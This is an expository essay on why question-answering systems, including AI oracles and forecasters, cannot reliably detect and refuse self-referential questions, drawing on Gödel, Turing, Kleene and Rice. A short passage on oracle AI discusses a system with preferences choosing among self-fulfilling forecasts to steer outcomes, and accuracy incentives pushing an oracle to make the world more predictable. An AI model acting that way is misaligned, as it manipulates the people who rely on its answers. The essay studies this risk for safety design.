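# Why question-answering systems cannot reliably screen out self-referential questions

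## Questions about their own answers, and the proposal to refuse them

A question-answering system outputs only answers to questions or refusals to answer. Examples include a search tool over a database, a program that judges statements of arithmetic, and an AI model that only makes forecasts. A few of the questions people ask such a system are about the answer it is about to give, sometimes openly and sometimes in disguise. For some of these, giving any answer makes that answer wrong. An obvious remedy is to detect such questions beforehand and refuse them, which works in some restricted settings but not in general.

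The simplest example is "Will you answer no to this question?" Suppose the system can output "yes", "no", or, if it abstains, "no answer".

| Output | What the output amounts to | What is then the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "I will answer no" | The system answered yes | Wrong |
| No | "I will not answer no" | The system answered no | Wrong |
| Abstain | Nothing | The system did not answer no | Nothing false asserted |

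Both "yes" and "no" would still be wrong if the system had more knowledge or more computing time. Abstaining avoids the error, so refusal looks like a solution. Its small drawback is that "no" becomes the correct answer once the system has abstained, and the system has not given it. The fourteenth-century logician Buridan included this puzzle, as "You will respond negatively", among twenty about self-referential propositions in *Sophismata*.

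### The reaction function

The third column of the table gives a function *f*, where *f*(*a*) is the answer that is correct once the system has produced the output *a*. For the opening question, *f*(yes) = no, *f*(no) = yes and *f*(abstain) = no. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) applies the same idea to forecasts and calls *f* a "reaction function", which gives the probability of an event after people have read the forecast. Heitzig also defines *f* for the empty answer, which can be read as a refusal. Its value serves as a baseline for what happens when nobody learns anything. A definite answer *a* is a fixed point if *f*(*a*) = *a*, meaning that it is still correct once the system has given it.

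Here, a question is self-referential if its correct answer depends on the system's answer to it, regardless of how the question is worded; that is, if *f* is not constant. We can then sort questions into four kinds by counting the fixed points of *f*.

| Kind | Example | *f*(yes) | *f*(no) | *f*(abstain) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not self-referential | "Is seven a prime number?" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
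| Self-referential, one fixed point | "Will you give this question a definite answer?" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Self-referential, several | "Will you answer yes to this question?" | yes | no | no | yes, no |
| Self-referential, none | "Will you answer no to this question?" | no | yes | no | none |

Only the last kind is paradoxical, because every definite answer the system can give is wrong. A yes-or-no question with three possible outputs has eight possible reaction functions, two of each kind. One of the two paradoxical functions belongs to the opening question. The other differs only in that *f*(abstain) = yes, and it belongs to the question "Will you answer no or abstain?"

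The middle two kinds are easy to confuse with paradox, because a careless answer to them can go wrong or look arbitrary. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers read the predictions. Each company earns 70% of what it would have earned without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a prediction, a prediction of 6 is wrong, because the company then earns 7.8. The question still has a right answer, 10.5, because that prediction produces a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

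When a question has several fixed points, the system must choose among them. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed while investors read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 correct, and the same holds for 0.8 (precariously) and 0.9. Her question gives no basis for choosing among these numbers, yet the choice affects her chance of success. With a powerful system, this may be a more serious worry than having no correct answer, since a system with preferences of its own could choose the answer that leads to the outcome it prefers. But it is a different problem, and it can be addressed without refusing the question, for instance by fixing the rule for choosing in advance.

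### Who wants a cure

Designers of AI systems meant only to answer questions have the most direct interest in this problem. In AI safety such a system is called an "oracle", a name that GreaterWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a discussion site, traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They hope that a very capable system with no means of acting would be safer than one that pursues goals in the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even if the confinement is perfect, the answers get out and people act on them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers a highly trusted oracle that someone asks about the stock market. It adds that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world easier to predict.

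The problem also arises in current designs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" in which one component estimates probabilities and a separate layer of code determines what to release. That layer can withhold an estimate and output a special symbol, "noprediction", instead. Any estimate it releases is meant to be a fixed point, a number that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it. A price forecast, for example, should allow for how the market will react to it. The paper notes that several such numbers may exist, or none.

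### What a screen would have to do

A screen is a procedure that inspects a question before the system answers it and decides whether to refuse. A reliable screen would have to refuse every paradoxical question, let the harmless ones through, and always finish. Meeting any two of these requirements is easy if the third is ignored. Refusing every question catches all the paradoxical ones and finishes immediately. A screen that refuses nothing is just as fast and never blocks a harmless question. A procedure that searches without limit for evidence of paradox might correctly sort every question on which it halts, but run forever on others.

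A system is sound if it never gives a wrong definite answer. Its coverage is the set of questions to which it gives a definite answer. Suppose a system faces just three questions: "Is seven prime?", "Is nine prime?" and "Will you answer no to this question?" If it answers yes to the first, answers no to the second and abstains on the third, it is sound and covers both questions about primes. No sound system can cover the third question. If the system also abstains on nine, it is still sound but covers only the first question. If it calls nine prime, it covers both questions about primes but is no longer sound. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing, so soundness alone is a poor measure of success.

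An abstention is an output. A program that is still running, like one that abstains, has given no false answer, but the person waiting cannot tell whether an answer will arrive in a minute or never. The screen is meant to replace that uncertainty with a definite "no answer", which it can do only if it finishes.

### Wording, logical content and causal effect

The simplest screen checks a question's wording. A program can search for phrases such as "this question" or "your answer", and the search always ends. But it refuses some harmless questions and misses some it is meant to catch. Hehner (2018), in *Objective and Subjective Specifications*, gives the example "What is the number of words in this question?" The search would refuse it because it contains "this question", yet the answer is nine no matter who answers or what they reply.

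The opposite failure, missing a self-referential question, is worse. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, constructs a question for Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that a sufficiently vast intellect could foresee the whole future. Let *V* be the set of all states of the universe in which Laplace is thinking the answer "yes" at a particular moment shortly before noon, and let *V′* be the set of states those become by noon. Earlier in the morning, someone asks Laplace whether the universe will be outside *V′* at noon. If he is thinking "yes" at the chosen moment, the universe will be inside *V′*, and if he is thinking "no", it will be outside, so he is wrong either way, whatever his computing power and whatever the laws of physics. The question need not mention Laplace or his answer, because one could in principle specify *V′* as a very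 long list of arrangements of particles.

Wolpert represents a device by two functions of the complete history *u* of the universe. *X*(*u*) is the device's setup, including the question put to it, and *Y*(*u*) is its conclusion, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can reliably answer whether some fact *g* holds, coded in the same way, if there is a setting *x* such that *Y*(*u*) = *g*(*u*) in every history where *X*(*u*) = *x*. Suppose *g*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*). Success would then require *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies. The device in this proof must conclude yes or no, so the result does not cover a device that can abstain.

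A better screen would examine a question's logical content, meaning what the question amounts to given its definitions and the facts about the system. It would let through "Will you either answer no to this question or not answer no to it?", which contains many suspicious phrases but is correctly answered yes whatever the system does. Given enough physics, it would also work out what the description of *V′* refers to. But the screen would have to establish that two differently worded statements are equivalent, which can be as hard as any problem in mathematics.

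A question can also be self-referential because its answer affects the outcome. "Will this start-up succeed?" is self-referential only because investors read the system's answer and then move their money. Neither its wording nor its logic refers to an answer. To detect this kind of self-reference, a screen needs to estimate the whole reaction function, which gives the outcome that would follow each possible answer, including those the system will not give. Evidence about those other answers is scarce because outcomes are observed only for the answer the system releases. Heitzig lists how to estimate these other values as an open question. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to learn to answer queries about the effect of releasing a given number. This makes the check possible in principle, but only as accurate as those predictions.

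A stricter rule would make the estimate unnecessary. For an oracle whose answers people will read, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose answers do not depend on anyone's knowing the answer, or at least questions where the best answer is the same as it would have been had the oracle left a blank. (Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody would ever read it.) This strictness makes sense for their aim, which is to stop an oracle from manipulating people, but the rule is much too broad as a screen against paradox. It would reject the question about the company's profit, even though that question has a single correct forecast, 10.5. Heitzig argues well against such strictness: people consult an oracle because they want the answer to move them, so influence on the world is not a defect. A screen that refused every question with a non-constant reaction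 function would refuse many of the questions worth asking.

### The same question, asked of someone else

Whether a question is paradoxical depends on who has to answer it. Hehner's example is "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?", with yes and no as the only permitted replies. If Carol replies yes, she is claiming that "no" would be correct for her, so her yes is wrong. If she replies no, she is claiming that she cannot correctly give the reply she has just given. Someone else, such as Dave, can correctly reply no. If "yes" replaces "no" in the question, the difficulty disappears for Carol too, because everyone can then correctly reply yes.

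Carol's own reply changes which answer is correct for her. The correct answer to "What is your name?" also varies with the person asked, but it is settled for each person before they reply, so the reaction function is constant.

A second system may therefore be able to answer a question that the first refuses. Wolpert's theorem allows for this, since another device may be able to infer the fact that defeats Laplace. But Wolpert also proves that two devices which people can set up independently of each other cannot each be guaranteed to infer the other's conclusions. Suppose that Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* thinking yes. If both were right, Bob would be thinking yes exactly when Alice was, and Alice would be thinking yes exactly when Bob was not. These conditions contradict each other, so at least one of them must be wrong.

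Passing the questions that the first system refuses to the second does not help either. Wolpert imagines Laplace building a team of such intellects, with an overseer that picks the right one for each question, and replies that the team and its overseer count as one device. The person asking sees a single output and can ask a question about that output.

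## A system that answers questions about arithmetic

Suppose that a system answers questions about whole numbers, and that its screen deletes any question containing "this question" or "you". "Will you answer no to this question?" fails at once. In 1962 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine published a sentence that contains neither phrase:

> "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

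To see what the sentence is about, carry out the instruction in it. Take the phrase inside the quotation marks and write it twice, first with the marks and then without. The result is Quine's sentence. It is therefore true if it is false and false if it is true, just like "This sentence is false". Yet its only pronoun, "its", refers to the quoted phrase and not to the sentence. (Programmers use the same trick to write "quines", programs that print their own text.)

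The trick also works on a question-answering system. Ask the system whether the following is true:

> "Yields a statement that the system will not affirm when preceded by its quotation" yields a statement that the system will not affirm when preceded by its quotation.

If the system answers yes, the statement is false. If it answers no or abstains, the statement is true.

A designer could ban "its quotation" too, but quotation marks are only one way of referring to an expression. The web page *gödel’s incompleteness illustrated* (2017) presents a puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a machine that prints strings of the symbols ~, P, N and brackets. The "norm" of a string X is the string X(X). The sentence PN(X) means that the machine can print the norm of X, and ~ means "not". So ~PN(~PN) is true exactly when the machine cannot print the norm of ~PN, which is the sentence itself.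 If the machine prints only true sentences, it can never print this one, so the sentence is true. The sentence refers to itself through an operation that applies an expression to itself, without a pronoun or quotation marks. Ordinary arithmetic can express such an operation without a special symbol.

### Turning sentences into numbers

Statements of arithmetic are about numbers, so one can be about other statements only if numbers stand for those statements. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), the logician Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* (2020) explains a simplified version of his scheme by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. The simplified version gives twelve basic symbols the numbers 1 to 12. For example, "~" has 1, "=" has 5, "0" has 6, and "s", meaning "the successor of",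 has 7. Variables have prime numbers above 12, such as 17 for *y*.

A formula's number is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, one for each symbol in order, with each prime raised to its symbol's number. The formula 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 6, 5 and 6, so its number is 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can work back from 243,000,000 to the formula.

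Facts about a formula's text now correspond to facts of arithmetic. For example, the formula ~(0 = 0) begins with "~", whose number is 1, so the formula's number is divisible by 2 but not by 4.

Replacing a variable also becomes a calculation. The formula *y* = 0 has the number 2¹⁷ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 497,664,000,000. Putting 0 in place of *y* produces 0 = 0, which corresponds to dividing the formula's number by 2¹¹. The function sub(*m*, *n*) gives the number of the formula that results from putting the number *n* in place of the variable in formula number *m*, so sub(497,664,000,000, 0) = 243,000,000. Larger values of *n* make the calculation longer, because 3, for example, is written as sss0 and the symbols after it have to shift, but the calculation is still mechanical.

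The number *n* can be that of the formula itself. Replacing *y* with 497,664,000,000 in *y* = 0 produces the sentence "497,664,000,000 = 0". It is false and harmless, but it mentions the number of the formula it came from. Such a substitution is the arithmetical counterpart of writing a phrase after its own quotation.

### The diagonal lemma

Let *T* be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms that a program can recognise, together with the usual rules of proof. *T* must be able to verify any finite calculation with whole numbers. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for addition and multiplication, is more than enough. *On the relationships between some meta-mathematical properties of arithmetical theories* (2023) notes that a much weaker theory, R, can define every computable function. R also proves every true statement that some number passes a given mechanical check.

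The diagonal lemma concerns any property *A*(*x*) of numbers that the language of *T* can express. For each such property there is a sentence *D* for which *T* proves

*D* if and only if *A*(the number of *D*).

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds *D* as follows.

1. Write a formula *S*(*x*, *y*, *z*) that holds exactly when *z* = sub(*x*, *y*). *T* can express this because substitution is a mechanical calculation.
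2. Let *B*(*x*) be the formula "there is a number *y* such that *A*(*y*) and *S*(*x*, *x*, *y*)". In words, putting the number *x* into formula number *x* yields a sentence whose number has the property *A*.
3. Like every formula, *B*(*x*) has a number. Call it *k*.
4. Put *k* in place of *x*. The result, *B*(*k*), is the sentence *D*.

*D* is true exactly when sub(*k*, *k*) has the property *A*. By definition, sub(*k*, *k*) is the number of the sentence obtained by putting *k* into formula number *k*. Formula number *k* is *B*(*x*), and putting *k* into it gives *D*, so sub(*k*, *k*) is the number of *D*. *T* can verify this calculation, so it proves that *D* holds exactly when the number of *D* has the property *A*.

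A phrase filter would miss *D*, because *D* consists of the formula for *A*, the formula for substitution and one enormous numeral, all of which can occur in harmless sentences. A filter that looks for sentences containing their own number would miss it too. *D* contains *k*, the number of *B*(*x*), and under the usual numberings no sentence can contain the numeral for its own number. Gödel remarks in a footnote that his sentence only appears to be circular. It is about a formula picked out by a calculation, and that formula turns out to be the sentence itself only after the calculation is done.

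Gödel built his sentence for a single property, having no proof in the system he was studying. In *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, the logician Peter Smith traces the general construction to Rudolf Carnap, who noticed in 1934 that any expressible property would do. But Carnap proved only that *D* and *A*(the number of *D*) are either both true or both false. The modern lemma adds that *T* can prove them equivalent. Using *T* to work out the answer to *D* requires this stronger version.

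### A sentence about the system's own output

Let *F* be a system that takes any sentence of arithmetic, always finishes, and outputs yes, no or an abstention. If it has a screen, the screen is part of *F*. Because *F* is a program, "*F* does not answer yes to sentence number *x*" is a property of numbers that *T* can express. The lemma therefore supplies a sentence *D* for which *T* proves

*D* if and only if *F* does not answer yes to *D*.

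*F*'s run on *D* is a finite calculation, so *T* can verify it and prove which output *F* gave.

| Output of *F* on *D* | What *T* proves about *F* | What *T* proves about *D* | Verdict on *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | *F* answers yes to *D* | *D* is false | Wrong |
| No | *F* does not answer yes to *D* | *D* is true | Wrong |
| Abstain | *F* does not answer yes to *D* | *D* is true | Nothing false asserted |

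*D* has the same reaction function as "Will you answer no or abstain?", so it is a paradoxical question for *F*. *F* can avoid an error only by abstaining, and abstaining makes *D* true. Anyone with a copy of *F*'s program can run it on *D*, see that it abstains and correctly answer yes. *D* need not be deep or obscure, and answering it this way takes only a little more computing time than *F* used.

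*T* either proves or refutes *D*, because *F* always finishes. Gödel's own sentence, by contrast, can be neither proved nor refuted in the theory for which he built it, and people recognise its truth by reasoning about that theory from outside.

Whether *T* can prove *D* depends on whether the program's search must end. Suppose that *T* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Let a program check the proofs in *T* one after another and answer yes if it finds a proof of the sentence it was given. If the search has no limit, "the program does not answer yes to *D*" amounts to "*T* does not prove *D*", so *D* is Gödel's sentence and the program searches for a proof forever. Now suppose the program checks every proof of up to a million symbols and then abstains. This program has a different *D*, and it cannot find a proof of it. If it did, it would answer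 yes, *T* would refute *D* as well as prove it, and *T* would be inconsistent. So the program abstains, and *T* therefore proves the new *D*, but only with a proof of more than a million symbols. Raising the limit produces another sentence whose shortest proof exceeds the new limit.

The designer might instead add an exception so that the system answers yes to *D*. The patched system, *F′*, answers *D* correctly, because *D* is about *F*, not *F′*. But the lemma gives a new sentence, *D′*, about *F′*.

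### Why a list of known bad sentences fails

A screen could keep a list of sentences like *D* and refuse anything equivalent to one of them. Comparing text is not enough, since "*D* and 0 = 0" is equivalent to *D*, and a determined questioner can find equivalents that are much harder to spot. The screen would have to recognise every sentence that *T* proves equivalent to *D*. For Peano arithmetic this is impossible. *Word problems and ceers* (Delle Rose, San Mauro and Sorbi, 2020) notes that the set of sentences provably equivalent to any given sentence is undecidable.

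Suppose a program could always determine whether *T* proves that a given sentence is equivalent to *D*. To find out whether *T* proves some other sentence *P*, we could give the program the sentence "*D* if and only if *P*". That sentence is equivalent to *D* exactly when "*D* if and only if (*D* if and only if *P*)" holds, which is logically equivalent to *P*. If *D* is true, both "if and only if"s drop out and leave *P*. If *D* is false, each of them acts as a "not", and the two cancel. The program could therefore always determine whether *T* proves a given sentence, which no program can do.

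Even with a perfect matcher, the screen would refuse too many sentences. Once *F* abstains on *D*, *T* proves *D*. Any two theorems of *T* are provably equivalent, so the screen would then have to refuse every theorem of *T*, including 0 = 0. Provable equivalence does not distinguish a sentence that is true because *F* refused it from one that would have been true anyway.

### How much a sound system must leave unanswered

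If the system had to abstain only on *D*, a designer might well accept the loss. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers how much a system loses in total by abstaining. He stresses that a system that always abstains is trivially sound, so the substantive question is how many correct answers a sound system can guarantee.

His argument uses a classical notion from the theory of computation. A set is computable if some program that always finishes can tell whether any given thing belongs to it. Two sets *A* and *B* with no members in common are computably inseparable if no computable set contains all of *A* and none of *B*. This can happen even if one program can list the members of *A* and another can list the members of *B*. Every member eventually appears on its list, but an item that has not yet appeared may turn up later on either list, or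 never. Any program that assigns every item to one side or the other will put some member of *A* or *B* on the wrong side.

Imamura's theorem concerns such a pair of listable sets, *A* and *B*. Let *S* be any set that contains all of *A* and none of *B*, and let the questions be "Is *x* in *S*?" for each *x*. Then no computable system that always outputs yes, no or an abstention can both be sound on these questions and cover all of *A* and *B*.

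Suppose such a system existed. It would give a definite answer for every member of *A* and *B*, and because it is sound, the answer would be yes for members of *A* and no for members of *B*. The set of inputs to which it answers yes would then contain all of *A* and none of *B*. This set would be computable, because anyone could test for membership by running the system and waiting for it to finish. But *A* and *B* are computably inseparable, so no such set exists.

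Letting the system abstain does not help, because the proof divides inputs only into those that receive a yes and all the others, so an abstention counts as a no.

A sentence is refutable in a theory *T* if *T* proves its negation. For a consistent *T*, the sentence *D* shows that the theorems and the refutable sentences are computably inseparable, meaning that no computable set contains every theorem and no refutable sentence. Suppose there were such a set, and let *F* answer yes to the sentences in it and no to all others. If *F* answers yes to *D*, then *T* refutes *D*, so the set contains a refutable sentence. If *F* answers no to *D*, then *T* proves *D*, so the set is missing a theorem. Both cases contradict the supposition. Therefore no program that always finishes can answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence, even if it may abstain on every sentence that *T*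 leaves open.

A system that always finishes must abstain or err on infinitely many of the sentences that *T* proves or refutes. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could put the correct answers to those sentences in a table. The patched system would then always finish and correctly answer every sentence that *T* settles, which the theorem rules out.

This also rules out a screen that always finishes and refuses exactly the sentences that *T* cannot settle. Any sentence that passed such a screen would have a proof or a refutation, and a search through all proofs would eventually find it. The screen and the search together would always finish and would answer every sentence that *T* settles. No program can do that, so a screen that always finishes must either let through some sentence on which the search runs forever or refuse some sentence that *T* settles.

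This obstacle disappears if the system doesn't always have to finish. Imamura points out that a program can list both sets at once, answer yes when its input appears among the theorems and no when it appears among the refutable sentences, and otherwise keep running. That system is sound and covers everything *T* settles, but its user may wait forever. Imamura also proves that for some more complicated pairs of sets, no program can soundly cover both sets, even if it may run forever on other inputs.

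Adding axioms to *T* does not help either, because the stronger theory settles more sentences but still leaves some open, and a program can find one. Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, discusses a stronger property, effective inseparability, which holds for the theorems and refutable sentences of Peano arithmetic. Given any two programs that list sets with no common member, one including all the theorems and the other all the refutable sentences, a third program can use their text to compute a sentence that appears on neither list. So for any system that answers correctly wherever Peano arithmetic gives an answer, even if it may run forever on other sentences, someone can compute a sentence that never receives a yes or a no. According to *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022), every consistent extension of R has the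 same property, provided that a program can list its theorems.

Imamura makes modest claims for the theorem. The mathematics is classical, and his contribution is to apply it to systems that may abstain. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that a sound system must leave some settled questions unanswered, but it does not show how often people would ask them.

### The same problem in other words

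The results so far start from a task that no program can do. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from problems that a program can solve and shows that letting people reword them is enough to cause errors.

In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. The task is to choose how long to run each treatment so that the total time is as short as possible. If *a*₁ is 1/10 and *a*₂ is 1/2, the patient should receive only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time, so there are many right answers. This is a small linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear conditions.

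The questioner may state the rates as computer programs. A program describes a number if, for every *n*, it can produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of that number. Infinitely many programs describe the same number, so one dosage problem has infinitely many equivalent wordings. Bastounis and colleagues say a system reasons consistently if it always finishes and, whenever it answers one wording correctly, gives no wrong answer to an equivalent one.

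It has been proved that, for some collections of arithmetic problems, a program can answer every problem correctly if each has one fixed wording. But if every equivalent wording of those problems is allowed, any program that always answers will be wrong infinitely often, no matter how much time and memory it has.

Each collection contains exactly one problem with more than one right answer, and in the dosage example it is the one in which the two rates are equal (*a*₁ = *a*₂). A program can compare different rates by computing better and better approximations until one is clearly larger, but if the rates are equal, the comparison never ends. If the equal-rates problem has only one wording, the program can store that wording with its answer. But no stored list can contain every pair of programs that describe the same number. A program that stops comparing after a while and guesses will go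 wrong when the rates differ only slightly.

Someone who has the system's program can write down questions that it gets wrong. For any number *N*, Bastounis and colleagues show how to produce *N* such failure sentences, each with a length of at most

length of the system's program + 3,300 + log *N*

characters, if the programs in the question are in the language MATLAB. The logarithm hardly matters, since a trillion failure sentences need only about a dozen more characters than one. The length of the system's program appears in the formula because the question contains that program. It uses the system's own code for arithmetic to generate the approximations to the rates. A question that appears to be about dosages is therefore self-referential, although no phrase in it refers to the system or its answer.

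Adding a second program to catch the errors also fails. Detecting whether the first program was wrong is strictly harder than the original problem. Any checker that always finishes will fail on some question at most 4,400 characters longer than the two programs combined, even if it receives a correct solution along with the question. A checker that makes random choices also cannot have a better than even chance of being right on every question.

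The paper's positive result is a system that can abstain. Given a question in any wording and a time limit of *M* minutes, the system outputs within that limit either "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". Raising *M* lets it answer more problems, and it can answer any problem with exactly one right answer if *M* is large enough. The time limit is essential, because no program without one can answer all of those problems correctly and abstain on all the others. The system always abstains on the problem with equal rates, even though any division of the dose would be correct.

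Each problem here is solvable, and one program can solve them all in a fixed wording. This differs from ordinary undecidability, where the usual proof that a system must err relies on an impossible problem, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. Bastounis and colleagues also show that answering the questions is strictly easier than recognising which wordings are equivalent, a task related to Rice's theorem about what programs can determine about other programs. As an illustration, they suppose that the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times *a*₁, where a program describes *a*₁. One can answer zero without knowing what *a*₁ is.

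The paper presents its result as a limit on any AI with human-like intelligence, which it argues must accept questions of every length and answer equivalent wordings alike. That is a broader conclusion than a designer should draw from the theorem. The proof depends on the numbers being given as programs. If the questioner writes the rates as 1/10 and 1/2, comparing them is trivial and the paradox does not arise. The length bound is also less of a concern for a large neural network than for a short program. The paper counts only the code that handles arithmetic towards the length, but a network may have no separate part for arithmetic. The useful lesson for a designer is that rewording a question can hide a copy of the system inside it, and that a system with a time limit can handle such a question soundly by giving up.

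### Arithmetic without multiplication

A designer can avoid all these problems by accepting fewer questions. Gödel showed that addition and multiplication of whole numbers, together with the usual logical vocabulary, are enough to form sentences that the axioms cannot settle. The diagonal lemma works only if the language can express substitution, and in the toy numbering every formula's number is a product of powers of primes, so the construction fails without multiplication.

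The theory of whole numbers with addition alone is called Presburger arithmetic, after the logician who studied it around 1930. It is decidable, which means that a program can correctly determine whether any given sentence in its language is true. Imamura cites it as a case to which his theorem does not apply. The screen passes sentences in the language of addition and rejects all others, including any with a multiplication sign. It checks only the symbols and always finishes. The decision program can then correctly answer every sentence that passes.

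The language can express multiplication by a fixed number as repeated addition, so one can ask whether coins worth 3 and 5 can make up every amount from 8 upwards (they can). One can also ask whether seven is prime, by asking whether two, three, four, five or six copies of some number add up to seven. But defining prime numbers in general requires multiplying two unspecified numbers, so one cannot ask in this language whether there are infinitely many primes. The language also has no general way to describe the run of a program. That excludes *D*, since no formula can express "*F* does not answer yes to sentence number *x*", but it also excludes harmless questions about what programs do.

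Imamura's other example of a decidable theory, Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, includes both addition and multiplication. No formula in its language defines the set of whole numbers, so the language cannot be used to number sentences and calculate with them as Gödel did. A system restricted to this language could answer many questions about algebra and geometry, but it would have to refuse a question as simple as whether an equation has a whole-number solution.

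## A program that asks the system and does the opposite

A language without multiplication excludes useful questions about programs, such as whether an update will crash a server or whether a script ever deletes a file. But if a system accepts questions about programs, someone can write a program that runs a copy of the system, asks it what the program itself will do, and then does the opposite of what the copy predicts. The program needs its own text to pose that question exactly.

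### How a program can obtain its own text

A program cannot hold a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to include another complete quotation, and so on without end. A quine, a program that prints its own text, avoids this by storing part of the text and computing the rest. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` is a line break and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the two-line program. The template is used once with quotation marks and once without, like the phrase in Quine's sentence.

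The program can do other things with its text besides printing it:

```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

The second line computes the text of all three lines and stores it as `t`. The third line prints the length of that text, which is 63 characters. Any other instruction could replace the third line.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is always possible. His recursion theorem says that for any program *Q* with two inputs, there is a program *p* such that running *p* on any input *y* gives the same result as running *Q* on the text of *p* together with *y*. The proof constructs *p* in three steps.

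1. For any texts *f* and *x*, let s(*f*, *x*) be the text of a program that takes an input *y* and runs *f* on *x* and *y*. Writing this text is mechanical, because it only requires storing *x* inside the new program.
2. Let *r* be the program that takes inputs *x* and *y* and runs *Q* on s(*x*, *x*) and *y*.
3. Let *p* be s(*r*, *r*).

Running *p* on *y* means running *r* on *r* and *y*, which in turn runs *Q* on s(*r*, *r*) and *y*, and s(*r*, *r*) is *p*. The third step does the same job as sub(*k*, *k*) in the diagonal lemma. So a programmer can write "let *t* be the text of this program" in any program, and a mechanical procedure will turn that into ordinary code.

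### The question about the star

Let *F* again be a system, including its screen, that always finishes. Let *M* be any program together with its input. For each *M*, we can write a program *P* that does the following.

1. Run *M*.
2. If *M* halts, write out the question "Does *P* ever print a star?", with the full text of *P* in it, and run a copy of *F* on that question.
3. Print a star unless the copy answers yes.

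Now someone puts the same question to *F*.

| Output of *F* | If *M* halts | If *M* never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No star, so *F* is wrong | No star, so *F* is wrong |
| No | A star, so *F* is wrong | No star, so *F* is right |
| Abstain | A star, nothing false asserted | No star, nothing false asserted |

If *M* never halts, *P* never reaches its second step, so the answer is no whatever *F* outputs, and the question is harmless. If *M* halts, both definite answers are wrong, so the question is paradoxical. *F* can then avoid a wrong answer only by abstaining, and if it does, anyone who runs *P* will see the star appear.

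A perfect screen would refuse the question exactly when *M* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *M*, and the recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose that a program *H* could always tell whether a program halts. Then another program could obtain its own text, run *H* on it, and run forever if *H* outputs "halts" but stop if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* would be wrong about that program, so *H* cannot exist. The perfect screen cannot exist either, because anyone could use it to find out whether *M* halts by writing *P* around *M* and checking whether the screen refuses the question.

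A screen can catch every paradoxical question of this kind by running *M* and refusing the question if *M* halts. But if the question is harmless, *M* never halts, so the screen never finishes. If the screen stops after a million steps, it has to admit or refuse the question even though *M* might still halt later.

The harmless cases can be very hard to recognise. Suppose *M* tries all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and all exponents *n* above 2, and halts if it finds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *M* never halts, so the answer is no. But to admit this question on good grounds, a screen has to prove that theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries.

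### Where Rice's theorem applies

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied programs that list sets of whole numbers. He showed that one can always determine whether a set has a property from a program that lists it only if the property is trivial, meaning that all such sets have it or none does. The usual modern version of the theorem covers any property of what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Rice adds that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", so the theorem does not rule out analysing one given program.

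A short proof again uses a program that does the opposite. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program has the property, and let *a* be a program that has it and *b* a program that lacks it. A new program can obtain its own text and run the detector on it. The new program then behaves exactly like *b* if the detector reports that the property is present, and exactly like *a* otherwise, so the detector is wrong in both cases.

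To apply the theorem to a screen, let *R* be a program that computes the reaction function, which maps each possible output of the system to what would be true if the system gave that output. Being constant and having no fixed point are both properties of the function *R* computes, and some programs have each property while others don't. So no screen can detect either property for every *R*.

This depends on the possibility that *R* runs forever. A yes-or-no question has only three possible outputs, so if *R* were guaranteed to finish, the screen could run *R* on each and read off the reaction function. When the answer can be any whole number, that guarantee is not enough. Let *R*(*n*) be *n* if *M* halts after exactly *n* steps, and *n* + 1 otherwise. *R* always finishes, because it runs *M* for at most *n* steps, but it has a fixed point exactly when *M* halts. A system that answers in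 whole percentages avoids this problem because the screen needs to try only 101 values.

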